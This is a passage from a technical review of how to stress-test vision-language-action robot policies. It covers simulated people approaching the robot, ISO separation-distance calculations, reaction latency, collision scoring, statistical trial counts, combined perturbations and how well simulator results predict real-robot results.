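| Scripted avatars (HARP-Bench) | Whole body, with events timed to the robot's actions | Limited to the available clips |
| Synthetic hands (MANO and GrabNet) | Many grips and held objects | The model ends at the wrist, so any forearm has to come from elsewhere |

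Rotating a recording of a person around the table is an easy way to create new approach directions, but it only works for some behaviours, such as crossing the table, which a person can do from any direction. If the person reached for a can in the original recording, then after a 90° rotation they will reach for an empty spot unless the can was at the centre of rotation. A scripted arm attached to a body is therefore the most practical choice for a direction test, because the tester can set each parameter separately. Recordings are a useful second check that the results also hold for natural movement.

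### A person who doesn't react

A replayed person takes no notice of the robot. Thumm and colleagues deal with part of this problem, the moments when a person has to wait for the robot, for example to take an object. Freezing the recording would look unnatural and looping it would make the body jump, so they let the playback time drift back and forth:

$$t' = t_I + \sum_i v_i \sin\big(\omega_i (t - t_I)\big)$$

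Here $t$ is the current time, $t_I$ is when the wait begins, and $t'$ is the point in the recording that the simulator shows. The sizes $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ change from episode to episode. The person sways slightly until the robot completes its step, then carries on. This is better than HandoverSim, an earlier benchmark in which, according to Thumm and colleagues, the hand stays motionless after presenting the object.

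However, a replayed person who waits for the robot still does not move out of its way. Most people would pull their hand back if a gripper came at it, so a replayed person probably causes more contacts than a real one would. A fixed path can also produce too few contacts, because a real person may hesitate, change direction and step into the detour that the robot has just chosen.

A simulated person who doesn't react to the robot can also walk into it after it has correctly stopped. If the tester counts this as an ordinary collision, the policy loses points for stopping. The simulator should therefore record how fast the robot was moving towards the person at first contact. Thumm and colleagues make a similar distinction between safe and critical contact. In their tasks that require touch, a safety layer slows the robot to 5 mm per second before contact.

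The fixed path's one advantage is that every policy faces the same human motion. A simulated person who reacted to the robot would move differently with each policy, making it harder to tell whether a lower collision rate came from the policy or from the person's caution.

### How much distance does a robot need?

Safety engineers have long had to work out how close a person can come before a machine must begin to stop, a limit they call the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines it as the smallest distance that still lets the robot stop before it hits the person.

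ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 2 of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, has a mandatory annex on this distance. It also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work beside people. The standard applies to industrial workplaces where everyone is a working adult, so it doesn't cover a child in a kitchen.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) writes out the ISO/TS 15066 calculation. With the two measurement errors combined into $Z$, it is

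$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z$$

The person moves towards the robot at speed $v_h$ while the robot reacts (for time $T_r$) and brakes (for time $T_s$). The robot moves at speed $v_r$ until it starts braking and then covers the braking distance $B$. $C$ allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensors detect it, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

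The usual value of $v_h$ comes from another standard, ISO 13855. It uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment. The 2024 edition, which SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2025) adopts for Slovenia, has separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. Pilz says the distance includes an extra term for the hazard's own movement when the direction is unknown.

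*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a single margin of 25 cm. If the robot moves towards a walking person at 0.5 m/s, it needs 0.2 s and 5 cm to brake. The last column of the table changes only the reaction time, to 0.84 s, which is realistic for a VLA model on a small computer.

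| Part of the distance (m) | Reaction in 0.15 s | Reaction in 0.84 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Braking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.94 | 2.39 |

Braking can matter as much as reaction time. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), an extra 60 ms of reaction time adds 16 cm to the required distance, while weaker braking adds 70 cm. Payload, wear and temperature all affect how quickly a real robot stops.

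### How far a person gets before the policy reacts

The 0.84 s comes from measurements by Agarwal and Raghunathan. In their tests, π0.5 produced 10 commands per call and the robot executed 20 per second, so an action chunk lasted 0.5 s. One call took 343 ms on the graphics processor built into a laptop chip.

If a person appears just after the cameras take a picture, the policy receives no image of them until the next one, 0.5 s later. It then takes 0.343 s to compute new commands. In those 0.84 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.35 m, more than the full reach of a Franka arm.

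This example assumes the worst case for the person's approach: they walk straight towards the arm and appear at the least convenient moment. Its other assumptions favour the robot: the policy responds correctly to the first picture that shows the person, the arm stops instantly, and the computer prepares each chunk while the arm executes the previous one. If the robot instead pauses to compute, as in the simple loop described at the start, it takes two calls and a chunk to respond to someone who appears just after a picture is taken. In those 1.19 s, the person walks 1.90 m, although the arm moves for only 0.5 s.

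Shorter chunks and faster calls both reduce the delay. Agarwal and Raghunathan cut the call time to 177 ms by removing unused inputs and halving the number of steps that turn noise into commands. The table gives the distance in metres that a person walks before the policy responds.

| Commands per chunk | Model call (ms) | Computes while moving | Pauses to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 343 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
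| 5 | 343 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 343 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 177 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 177 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 177 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

If a robot computes while moving, shortening the chunk stops helping once the chunk takes less time to execute than the model call, because the network cannot process a new picture until it finishes the current call. Shorter chunks may also reduce task success somewhat, since Kim and colleagues got their best results by executing each chunk in full.

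These delays are a strong argument against relying on the policy to protect people. Industrial systems use separate sensors and controllers that can stop the arm in the middle of a chunk. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the reaction time has to include worst-case execution times. The 343 ms figure was measured on one set-up and is not a guaranteed maximum.

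A simulator can leave out the delay. LIBERO's simulated clock advances only when the robot receives a command, so a simulated person normally stands still while the network computes. To include the delay, the tester must advance the person by 343 ms per call, or about seven control steps. During those steps, the arm should keep executing its old commands if the real robot moves while computing, and hold still if the real robot pauses.

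The camera's field of view sets another limit. The pinhole camera from the earlier example, 1 m from the can with a 45° field of view, covers a strip about 83 cm wide at that distance. A hand that enters at the edge of the strip at 1.6 m/s reaches the middle in 0.26 s, so a policy with a delay of 0.84 s could not respond in time unless the rest of the person had already come into view. Without that earlier view, the hand would have to move slower than about 0.5 m/s for the policy to respond before it reached the middle.

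### A scenario group for approach paths

The base task is again to put the soup can in the basket. In the base path, a hand and forearm cross the table slowly enough for the policy to respond. Every other setting changes one parameter.

| Parameter | Base path | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 60° | 30°, 90°, −30°, −60°, −90° |
| Height above the table | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Speed | 0.25 m/s | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6 m/s |
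| Moment of entry | The can has just left the table | The gripper is 10 cm from the can; the can is 10 cm from the basket |
| Behaviour | Crosses and leaves | Stops in the way for 10 s; reaches for the can before the robot grasps it |

This makes 14 settings, compared with 432 for every combination. The reach for the can must come before the grasp, so it should be compared with the crossing path that enters at the same moment. The tester should also delay each entry by a random fraction of the policy's cycle. Otherwise the person might always appear just before a new picture, which would make the policy look faster than it is.

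The group needs three controls:

- With no person, the tester finds out how often the policy completes the task anyway.
- A still person stands where the approach would begin, out of the arm's reach. If success falls here, the person's appearance is probably the cause.
- A moving person makes the same movement from further back, in view of the camera but out of reach. A further fall would point to movement in the image.

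Only a drop beyond all three controls is good evidence that the policy can't cope with a blocked path.

Holding out approach directions makes sense only for a policy that has trained with people. A policy fine-tuned on standard LIBERO has not seen a person approach from any direction, unless its pretraining included people. One test is to train the policy with people approaching from the robot's left and test it with people approaching from the right, though one side may be harder because the can and the basket are in different places.

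Training two policies can help show whether an unfamiliar approach direction hurts performance. One learns from demonstrations in which people arrive from 30° and 90°, and the other from −30° and −90°, so each side is familiar to one policy and new to the other. If both do worse on the side they weren't trained on, the unfamiliar direction is the likely cause. The 60° path on the familiar side tests whether a policy can handle a direction between two it was trained on.

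A planner that knows the person's whole path can record these demonstrations and also provide the feasibility check. It should complete the task without contact within the time limit, and it may wait for the person to leave. The person who stops in the way therefore has to move off again. If they stayed and no detour existed, a policy that correctly waited would run out of time and fail.

The tester should also replay each approach with a robot that ignores the person, and measure the time from the first camera image showing the person to the first contact. If this time is shorter than the policy's delay, the policy had no chance to respond. Such scenes test the cameras and the computer, so their results should be reported in a separate row.

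### Scoring more than success

Testers should report task completion, contact with the person, and time taken separately. If contact counts as failure, a policy that stops permanently when it sees a person and a policy that knocks the person's arm aside in every episode both have a success rate of zero, though they need different repairs. Collision rate alone would make the first policy look excellent, even though it never completes the task.

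Stopping for people can greatly reduce how much work a robot completes. Parma and colleagues ran a simulated arm through a repeated pick-and-place task for 15,000 s, with recorded human movements nearby. A standard safety controller, which could slow or stop the arm but not change its path, completed 41 laps. A controller that could leave the path completed 994, but strayed much further from the planned motion. The slowdown was much smaller in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, where stop zones that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added only 11% to production time.

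Distance is a useful score because it also captures near misses. HARP-Bench uses a fixed limit of 10 cm regardless of the arm's speed. The protective separation distance, $S$, depends on speed, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports how long a robot spent closer to people than that distance. For a VLA model, the tester could calculate $S$ at every time step from the current speeds and report the share of steps in which the moving robot was closer than $S$. Steps in which the robot stands still shouldn't count, because stopping is the required response.

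Two more measurements identify late reactions and freezing. The reaction delay runs from the first camera image that shows the person to when the arm leaves the path it took in the matching episode without a person. The restart delay runs from when the person leaves to the robot's next movement towards the goal. If the robot never restarts, the tester should report that as a separate outcome rather than just omit the episode from the average.

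### Can a vision-language model judge the danger?

Simulators record every contact but most real kitchens don't, so it would be convenient if a vision-language model could score the video instead. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this with TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot moves around a home with a person. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 each judged 900 short clips, based on three moments from each clip. For half of the clips, the task was to classify the robot as touching a person, touching something else or moving safely. For the other half, it was to predict whether either kind of contact was about to happen.

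The best macro-F1 score on either task was 56%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each of the three answers equal weight. One expert who judged the same clips scored 74%. The expert also had trouble recognising contact with furniture, since a light touch may leave no visible trace.

False alarms are the bigger problem for scoring. Some clips showed near misses, where the person was within 1.5 m but no contact followed. Given colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of these clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64% and Gemini Robotics-ER in 34%. The expert, with outside cameras as well, gave false warnings in 22%. Scoring with a model like GPT-5.5 would penalise a robot that passes a person closely but safely and favour one that freezes at a distance.

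When the models received only a map of the room with both paths drawn on it, instead of camera images, these false alarms fell to 34%, 28% and 6%. But with the map alone, Gemini Robotics-ER scored 24% at recognising current contact, which is worse than guessing. Depth images didn't reliably help either.

These results come from a walking robot about a metre long, so a fixed arm at a table might be easier or harder to judge. Newer models may also do better. For now, testers scoring real video should have people check it and use contact sensors where the robot has them.

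## How many trials does a comparison need, and what do combined changes show?

If a tester runs every episode with and without a change, about 60 pairs are usually enough to detect a 20-point drop in success, while a 5-point drop can take 500 to 1,000. Showing that a robot almost never hits people takes thousands of episodes. Testing combined changes also takes large samples. In the largest test of two changes at once, success fell by more than their separate effects predict. No published study appears to have combined a moved camera with an unfamiliar tool or an approaching person.

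### How uncertain is a success rate?

A policy that succeeds in 63 of 70 episodes has a measured success rate of 90%, but a somewhat better or worse policy could easily have produced the same count. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with $k$ successes in $n$ episodes. Its ends, $p_L$ and $p_U$, satisfy

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

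where $X$ is the number of successes. A policy with a true rate of $p_L$ would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and a policy with a true rate of $p_U$ would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time.

In an example from NVIDIA's RoboLab post, a 90% success rate over 70 episodes has a 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. The same rate over 1,030 episodes has an interval of 88.0% to 91.8%. Almost 15 times as many episodes make the interval about a quarter as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

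*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, uses only 10 episodes per task. It reports an uncertainty for a single task of about ±30 points near a 50% success rate and ±19 points near 90%. The second figure is an approximation that breaks down near 100%, since it implies success rates of up to 109%. For 9 successes in 10 episodes, the exact interval is 55.5% to 99.7%.

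Yang, Dagli and colleagues therefore report averages over many tasks. They recommend at least 100 episodes per task for claims about one task or for differences below 10 percentage points. But 100 episodes are too few to detect such small differences on a single task. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 40% between two separate sets of episodes, each set needs about 390.

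They conclude from their own camera test that policies depend more on the wrist camera's position than on the external camera's. π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time with the external camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved. These rates are consistent with 20 episodes each, or 17 successes against 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. But π0-FAST and π0 also did worse with the wrist camera moved. Together, the three models succeeded in 36 of 60 episodes with the external camera moved and 19 of 60 with the wrist camera moved, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

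### Running the same episode twice

Some starting states are harder than others, which adds noise when a tester compares two separate sets of episodes. Paired trials remove much of it. The tester runs each saved starting state twice, once with the change and once without, using the same random seed for the policy. Suppose 100 starting states give these results:

| | Success with the change | Failure with the change |
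|---|---|---|
| **Success without it** | 78 | 12 |
| **Failure without it** | 2 | 8 |

Success falls from 90% to 80%. McNemar's test uses only the 14 pairs whose outcomes differ, not the 86 whose outcomes match. If the change had no effect, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen 1.3% of the time. An unpaired test comparing 90 successes with 80 would give about 7%, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a drop.

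The number of pairs a tester needs depends on the size of the drop, $d$, and on the share of pairs with different outcomes, $q$:

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

| True drop | 15% of pairs differ | 30% of pairs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 469 pairs | 940 pairs |
| 10 points | 116 pairs | 234 pairs |
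| 20 points | Impossible | 57 pairs |

One entry in the last row is impossible because a 20-point drop requires at least 20% of the outcomes to change. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, also gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference.

Pairing helps less with policies such as π0.5, because even the same random noise can have a different effect once the images change. A tester can run the unchanged scenes twice with different seeds to see how many outcomes flip by chance. If 20% do, a large $q$ is weak evidence that the camera change had an effect.

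### What zero collisions can show

Suppose a robot works near a simulated person for 100 episodes and never touches them. If its true collision rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this chance to 5% for $n$ episodes gives the largest rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. (A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has only 2.5% in this tail, so its upper end is about $3.7/n$.) So 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of 3%. At that rate, if people reached across a robot's table 200 times a day, there would be about six collisions a day.

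The robot needs 3,000 episodes without a collision to bring the upper bound on its collision rate down to 1 in 1,000. A single collision in $n$ episodes raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. In LIBERO-Safety's scenes with unfamiliar hands, the motion planner never collided. If it ran the benchmark's usual 150 episodes, its true collision rate could still be as high as 2%.

This limit hardly matters for current VLA models. A policy that hits the person in 20% of episodes will almost certainly do so at least once in the first 20 episodes. The limit becomes important once policies improve and a developer wants to claim that one is safe.

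A result of no contacts also covers only the kinds of approach that the tester sampled. If a hand arrives from the robot's left in 3,000 episodes without contact, those episodes show nothing about an arm from the right, and 3,000 near-copies of one approach give far weaker evidence than 3,000 varied ones. By counting near misses, a tester can still distinguish two policies with no contacts in 300 episodes if one comes within 2 cm of people much more often.

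### Dividing a fixed budget

The number of episodes is settings × tasks × starting states per task × repeats. Counting controls, the scenario groups proposed above have 13 camera settings, 12 tools and 17 approach settings, or 42 in total. The table shows what 10,500 episodes would allow, assuming that 30% of pairs differ.

| Settings tested | Episodes per setting | Smallest drop usually detected |
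|---|---|---|
| 42 | 250 | About 10 points |
| 21 | 500 | About 7 points |
| 10 | 1,050 | About 5 points |

If a tester compares 41 settings with a control at the 5% level, about two will seem harmful by chance even if none is. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

For the camera, 250 episodes are better divided among 25 tasks with 10 starting states each than among 5 tasks with 50, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested 40 LIBERO tasks with 10 starting states each. They calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, which keeps related episodes together. For one result, the interval was about ±8 points, whereas treating the 400 starting states as independent would have given about ±6. The 400 states therefore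 provided only as much information as roughly 180 independent ones.

The tool and approach groups have one base task each, so their results would cover only pressing a button and moving a soup can. This limitation is worse if a tester runs episodes back to back without a reset. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory jobs, recommends counting whole runs in that case, because each job starts in the state the previous one left.

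A tester can also save episodes by stopping early, but only with a statistical test designed for repeated checks. Running an ordinary test after every ten episodes and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a suitable sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures other than success and failure, which could include the distance by which a tool misses its target.

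Each of these intervals describes one trained network and doesn't account for variation between training runs. Training again from a different random seed could give a better or worse network. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, THE COLOSSEUM used one training seed per baseline and gave no intervals. One seed is enough to describe those particular networks, but a claim about a training method needs several training runs.

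### What should happen when two changes coincide?

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97.1% of unchanged scenes, 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% from a new starting pose. These are OpenVLA-OFT's rates in the single-change tests. If the two changes do their damage independently, each leaves the policy with a fixed share of its success. The camera leaves 61.5% of it and the starting pose leaves 38.3%. With both, the expected success rate is

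$$97.1\% \times \frac{59.7}{97.1} \times \frac{37.2}{97.1} \approx 22.9\%$$

Fei and colleagues test this idea in LIBERO-Plus with a measure they call the compositionality gap. Let $s_{ij}$ be the success rate, where $i$ is 1 if the first change is present and 0 if it is absent, and $j$ does the same for the second. Imagine pooling the successful episodes from all four conditions, with equally many trials of each. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among these successes. In other words, it is the share of successes that had both changes, minus the share that had the first times the share that had the second. With $S = s_{00} + s_{01} + s_{10} + s_{11}$,

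$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}$$

Putting both terms over $S^2$ and multiplying out gives

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11}) - (s_{10}s_{01} + s_{10}s_{11} + s_{11}s_{01} + s_{11}^2)}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}$$

Since $S^2$ is positive, the gap has the same sign as $s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}$. It is zero when the losses multiply, that is, when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the formula that gave 22.9%. A negative gap means that the combination does more harm than multiplied losses would.

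### Are the gaps consistently negative?

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on six kinds of change, alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out language changes because the model barely uses its instructions. The table shows six of the pairs. The expected rates use the unchanged-condition rate of 97.1% from the single-change tests, because the table of pairs has no unchanged condition. The p-values come from the study's chi-square tests.

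| Changes | Expected success (%) | Observed success (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.7 | 0.0000003 |
| Background and noise | 63.1 | 51.1 | 0.00006 |
| Layout and noise | 52.8 | 44.6 | 0.002 |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1 | 19.1 | 0.009 |
| Light and starting pose | 33.1 | 29.7 | 0.09 |
| Layout and light | 60.7 | 57.2 | 0.27 |

Fei and colleagues describe the gap as consistently negative, and all 15 observed rates are below the expected ones, by 3 to 13 points. The control, the success rate with no changes, is missing, but the gap would be negative whatever that rate was, because every observed rate is lower even than the plain product of the two single-change rates.

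Twelve of the 15 pairs have p-values below 0.05, but only five of those survive a Bonferroni correction. The pair that combines camera and starting pose, the two most harmful changes, is not among the five. However, the chi-square test in the paper's supplement uses only the successes, which wastes information. Including the failures makes all 15 gaps significant at the 5% level, and 13 of them after correction, if the unchanged rate also comes from 2,000 trials and the trials were independent. The trials came from a limited set of tasks, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than this.

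The background result is the most useful for choosing tests. New background textures were the least harmful single change, but they made moving the camera far more harmful than expected. Testers who combined only the worst single changes would have missed this pair.

Some of the gaps may arise simply because a moved camera and a moved object can together push the object out of view, even when neither does so alone. New textures can't push an object out of view, so this doesn't explain the largest gap. Still, Fei and colleagues go too far in calling generalisation "intrinsically non-decomposable", since they tested only one model and one range of sizes for each change.

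### Failures that appear only in combination

Average rates can't show whether the same starting states fail under each change. Sawada and Kasahara tested this with LIBERO-CTRL, which changes the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, instruction and accuracy of the robot's movements. They ran each starting state with every change alone and then with all six together, at three levels of severity and with six policies. They count two kinds of surprise:

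- An emergent failure is a starting state where the policy succeeds with each change alone but fails with all six.
- A compensated success is one where it fails with at least one change alone but succeeds with all six.

At the middle level, OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes in 400 starting states. More than a quarter of the outcomes therefore differed from what the single-change tests would predict, but the average barely reflects this because the two counts nearly cancel. With VLA-JEPA at the mildest level, three quarters of the failures under all six changes were emergent, so no single-change test would have revealed them.

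Many of the compensated successes may be luck. A policy that succeeded at random 95% of the time in every condition would pass all six single tests from only 74% of starting states, and about 25% of all starting states would count as compensated successes. Emergent failures are harder to explain by luck, since the same policy would have them from under 4% of starting states.

Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies whose actions are random, and both surprises occurred about as often as before. The difference between the two rates was less stable, and for π0.5 at the middle level it shrank from 7 points to 3. Steady rates don't rule out chance, because purely random flips would also occur at a steady rate. Checking whether the same starting states flipped again would be a stronger test.

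Other benchmarks search for harmful combinations. *VLA-GAUGE* groups its changes into those that affect the images, the spatial layout and the robot's control. It first tried 268 settings one at a time on 18 scenes, using the two strongest models. It then compared 7 combinations of groups and 15 of individual factors, and kept three. On average, the 12 models tested kept 16.5% of their normal performance with changes from one group and 2.9% with changes from all three groups. Because *VLA-GAUGE* chose combinations that did great damage, these figures don't estimate the effect of a typical combination.

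Training on such combinations seems to help. π0.5 gained 31.8 points on a selected combination after training on similar ones, compared with 10.9 points after training on LIBERO-Plus's single changes. But the test had only 11 scenes and used the same kind of combination that the version with the larger gain was trained on.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) applies all of its changes at once in one condition. Like LIBERO-CTRL's six-way condition, this gives a quick warning but doesn't show which changes interact.

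### Which combinations should come first?

The moved camera and the unfamiliar tool are the best pair of changes to combine first. With the usual 15 cm rod, a policy can ignore a misleading third-person view and move its hand to a familiar position. That position is wrong for a 20 cm rod, so the policy has to find the rod's tip and the button in the images. Moving the camera could therefore hurt performance much more with the longer rod.

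The tester has to move the camera in both directions, because the errors from the camera shift and the rod length can cancel. Suppose a camera views the rod from the side, 1 m away, and slides 5 cm in the direction the rod points. A policy that converts pixels into positions as before will stop its hand 5 cm short. If the rod is also 5 cm too long, its tip lands exactly on the button. If the camera slides the other way, the errors add and the tip overshoots by 10 cm. A test with only the first slide would record a success and wrongly suggest that the policy handles both changes well.

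The next priority is to test a changed tool together with an approaching person, because a longer tool can hit and injure someone whom the gripper would have missed. The safety filter that Agarwal and Raghunathan tested covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, so a tester would have to add the tool's shape. A moved camera together with an approaching person can be tested after that. The main question in that test is how much later the person comes into view, which the tester can calculate before running the policy.

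Both tests with people make sense only for policies that already avoid people under normal conditions. If a policy ignores everyone, a new camera position can't make its reactions much worse. Sawada and Kasahara had a similar problem with PredVLA, a very small model. Rewording the instructions was enough to almost disable it, so combining all six changes, which left it succeeding in at most 1.2% of episodes, could do little further damage. It is better to choose levels at which each change alone leaves the policy with a success rate of 50% to 80%.

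Each pair of changes needs four conditions with the same starting states: no change, each change alone, and both. Suppose success is 95% with no change, 80% with the moved camera and 70% with the new tool, so 59% is expected with both. With 250 independent episodes per condition, the difference between the observed rate and the expected 59% is uncertain by about ±9 points, too much to detect most of the gaps in LIBERO-Plus. With 1,000 episodes, the uncertainty falls to about ±4 points. A tester with a limited budget will therefore learn more from measuring one pair well than from testing all three pairs and the triple combination.

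## Do failures in the simulator predict failures on a real robot?

Failures in the simulator often predict failures on a real robot when researchers have tuned the simulator to that robot. Policies' results in such simulators have tracked their results on the real robot, even after several kinds of change to the scene. LIBERO doesn't reproduce any particular real set-up, and none of the sim-and-real comparisons below covers unfamiliar tools or approaching people.

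### What has to carry over

A simulator could correctly predict a policy's success rate, the ranking of several policies, or the ranking of changes in test conditions by how much they lower success. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of simulated episodes under normal conditions, 90% in dim light and 50% with a moved camera, while the real robot succeeds in 75%, 65% and 35%. The simulated rates are 15 to 25 points too high, but the simulator correctly predicts that moving the camera lowers success more than dimming the light.

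Ranking the changes is the least demanding of the three. Exact success rates would give both rankings. Ranking policies also requires the simulator's errors to affect different models about equally, and its images may degrade one image encoder's output more than another's. Ranking the changes only compares a policy with itself, so an error that lowers all its scores by a similar amount doesn't affect the order. The ranking can still be wrong if the simulator exaggerates one kind of change, for instance by making shadows too dark.

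This ranking is also the most useful result for a stress test, because testers can use it to decide which conditions to try first on the real robot, where trials are slow and expensive.

Most studies check the ranking of policies instead. They often report the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, add a measure called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

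$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $S_i$ is its simulated one. For each policy, the formula takes the simulator's worst ranking mistake involving that policy, measured by the gap in real success rate between the two misordered policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps the last two, the MMRV is 0.03, and if it swaps the first two, it is 0.20. A tester could apply the same formula to a single policy under several changes, with $i$ denoting the change.

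### Simulators tuned to a real robot

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that imitate two common real set-ups. They replayed recorded robot commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its hand followed the recorded path. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and took object textures from photographs. The policies had learned only from real recordings.

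In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across about 1,500 episodes. They also compared how sensitive the policies were to changes in conditions such as lighting, background and camera position, so they tested at least some of the same changes in both settings. The project page gives new textures on the robot's arm as another example of a changed condition.

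SIMPLER is dated. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it doesn't support policies with a wrist camera, and that a later study found it failed to predict the performance of newer VLA models. The wrist camera raised OpenVLA-OFT's score by 43 points when the other camera moved, so a simulator without one is a poor guide to how current policies respond to a camera shift.

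Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran the best-matched test, in *REALM*. They tested three policies on seven tasks under five visual and behavioural changes, in a real laboratory and in a simulated version of it, for nearly 800 pairs of episodes. They scored each episode by how far the robot got, such as reaching, grasping or lifting the object. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated under each of the five changes, and most were close to equal. If the scores are nearly equal, the ranking of the changes should also carry over to the real robot, at least where the differences are large.

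*The Colosseum* (2024) did something similar with older policies. It reports that success under its simulated changes correlated with success under similar real ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.614. The simulated results therefore accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones, which is useful, but the simulator could still rank individual changes wrongly.

How well simulated results predict real ones depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies on real robots and in three simulators. The rank correlation was 0.700 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.400 for SIMPLER. When only the wording of the instructions changed, VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly and REALM's correlation was 0.600, so no simulator was best for everything. The paper also compares the ranking of changes, and simulators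 that ranked the policies better also tended to reproduce the real effects of the changes better. VLA-Arena, which runs on the same physics engine as LIBERO, overstated the harm from changes of layout relative to changes that call for different behaviour.

### Comparisons without matching changes

RoboLab uses NVIDIA's Isaac simulator to test policies trained only on DROID, a large set of real recordings. Yang and colleagues checked the results against those from RoboArena, where many laboratories test policies on real robots. Both benchmarks ranked four policies in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Yang and colleagues moved the cameras and changed the lighting only in simulation, so the match does not show whether those changes do the same harm on a real robot.

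*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real tasks across three types of robot. Twelve of the simulated tasks vary the background, lighting, clutter and target objects. The real tasks keep the layout and lighting constant so that other laboratories can reproduce the results, so they apparently don't repeat those changes. Researchers can therefore use RoboDojo to compare how policies rank in simulation and on real robots, but not to compare which changes cause the most failures in each.

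Even the ranking of policies depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated leaderboard because it did well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, although it struggled with precise movements. The website Understanding Robots points out that a couple more tasks requiring precise movements might have put another model first.

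Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four models on a real two-armed robot that had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold shorts. The table gives average success rates (%).

| Model | Trained conditions | Objects moved | New objects, also moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
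| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

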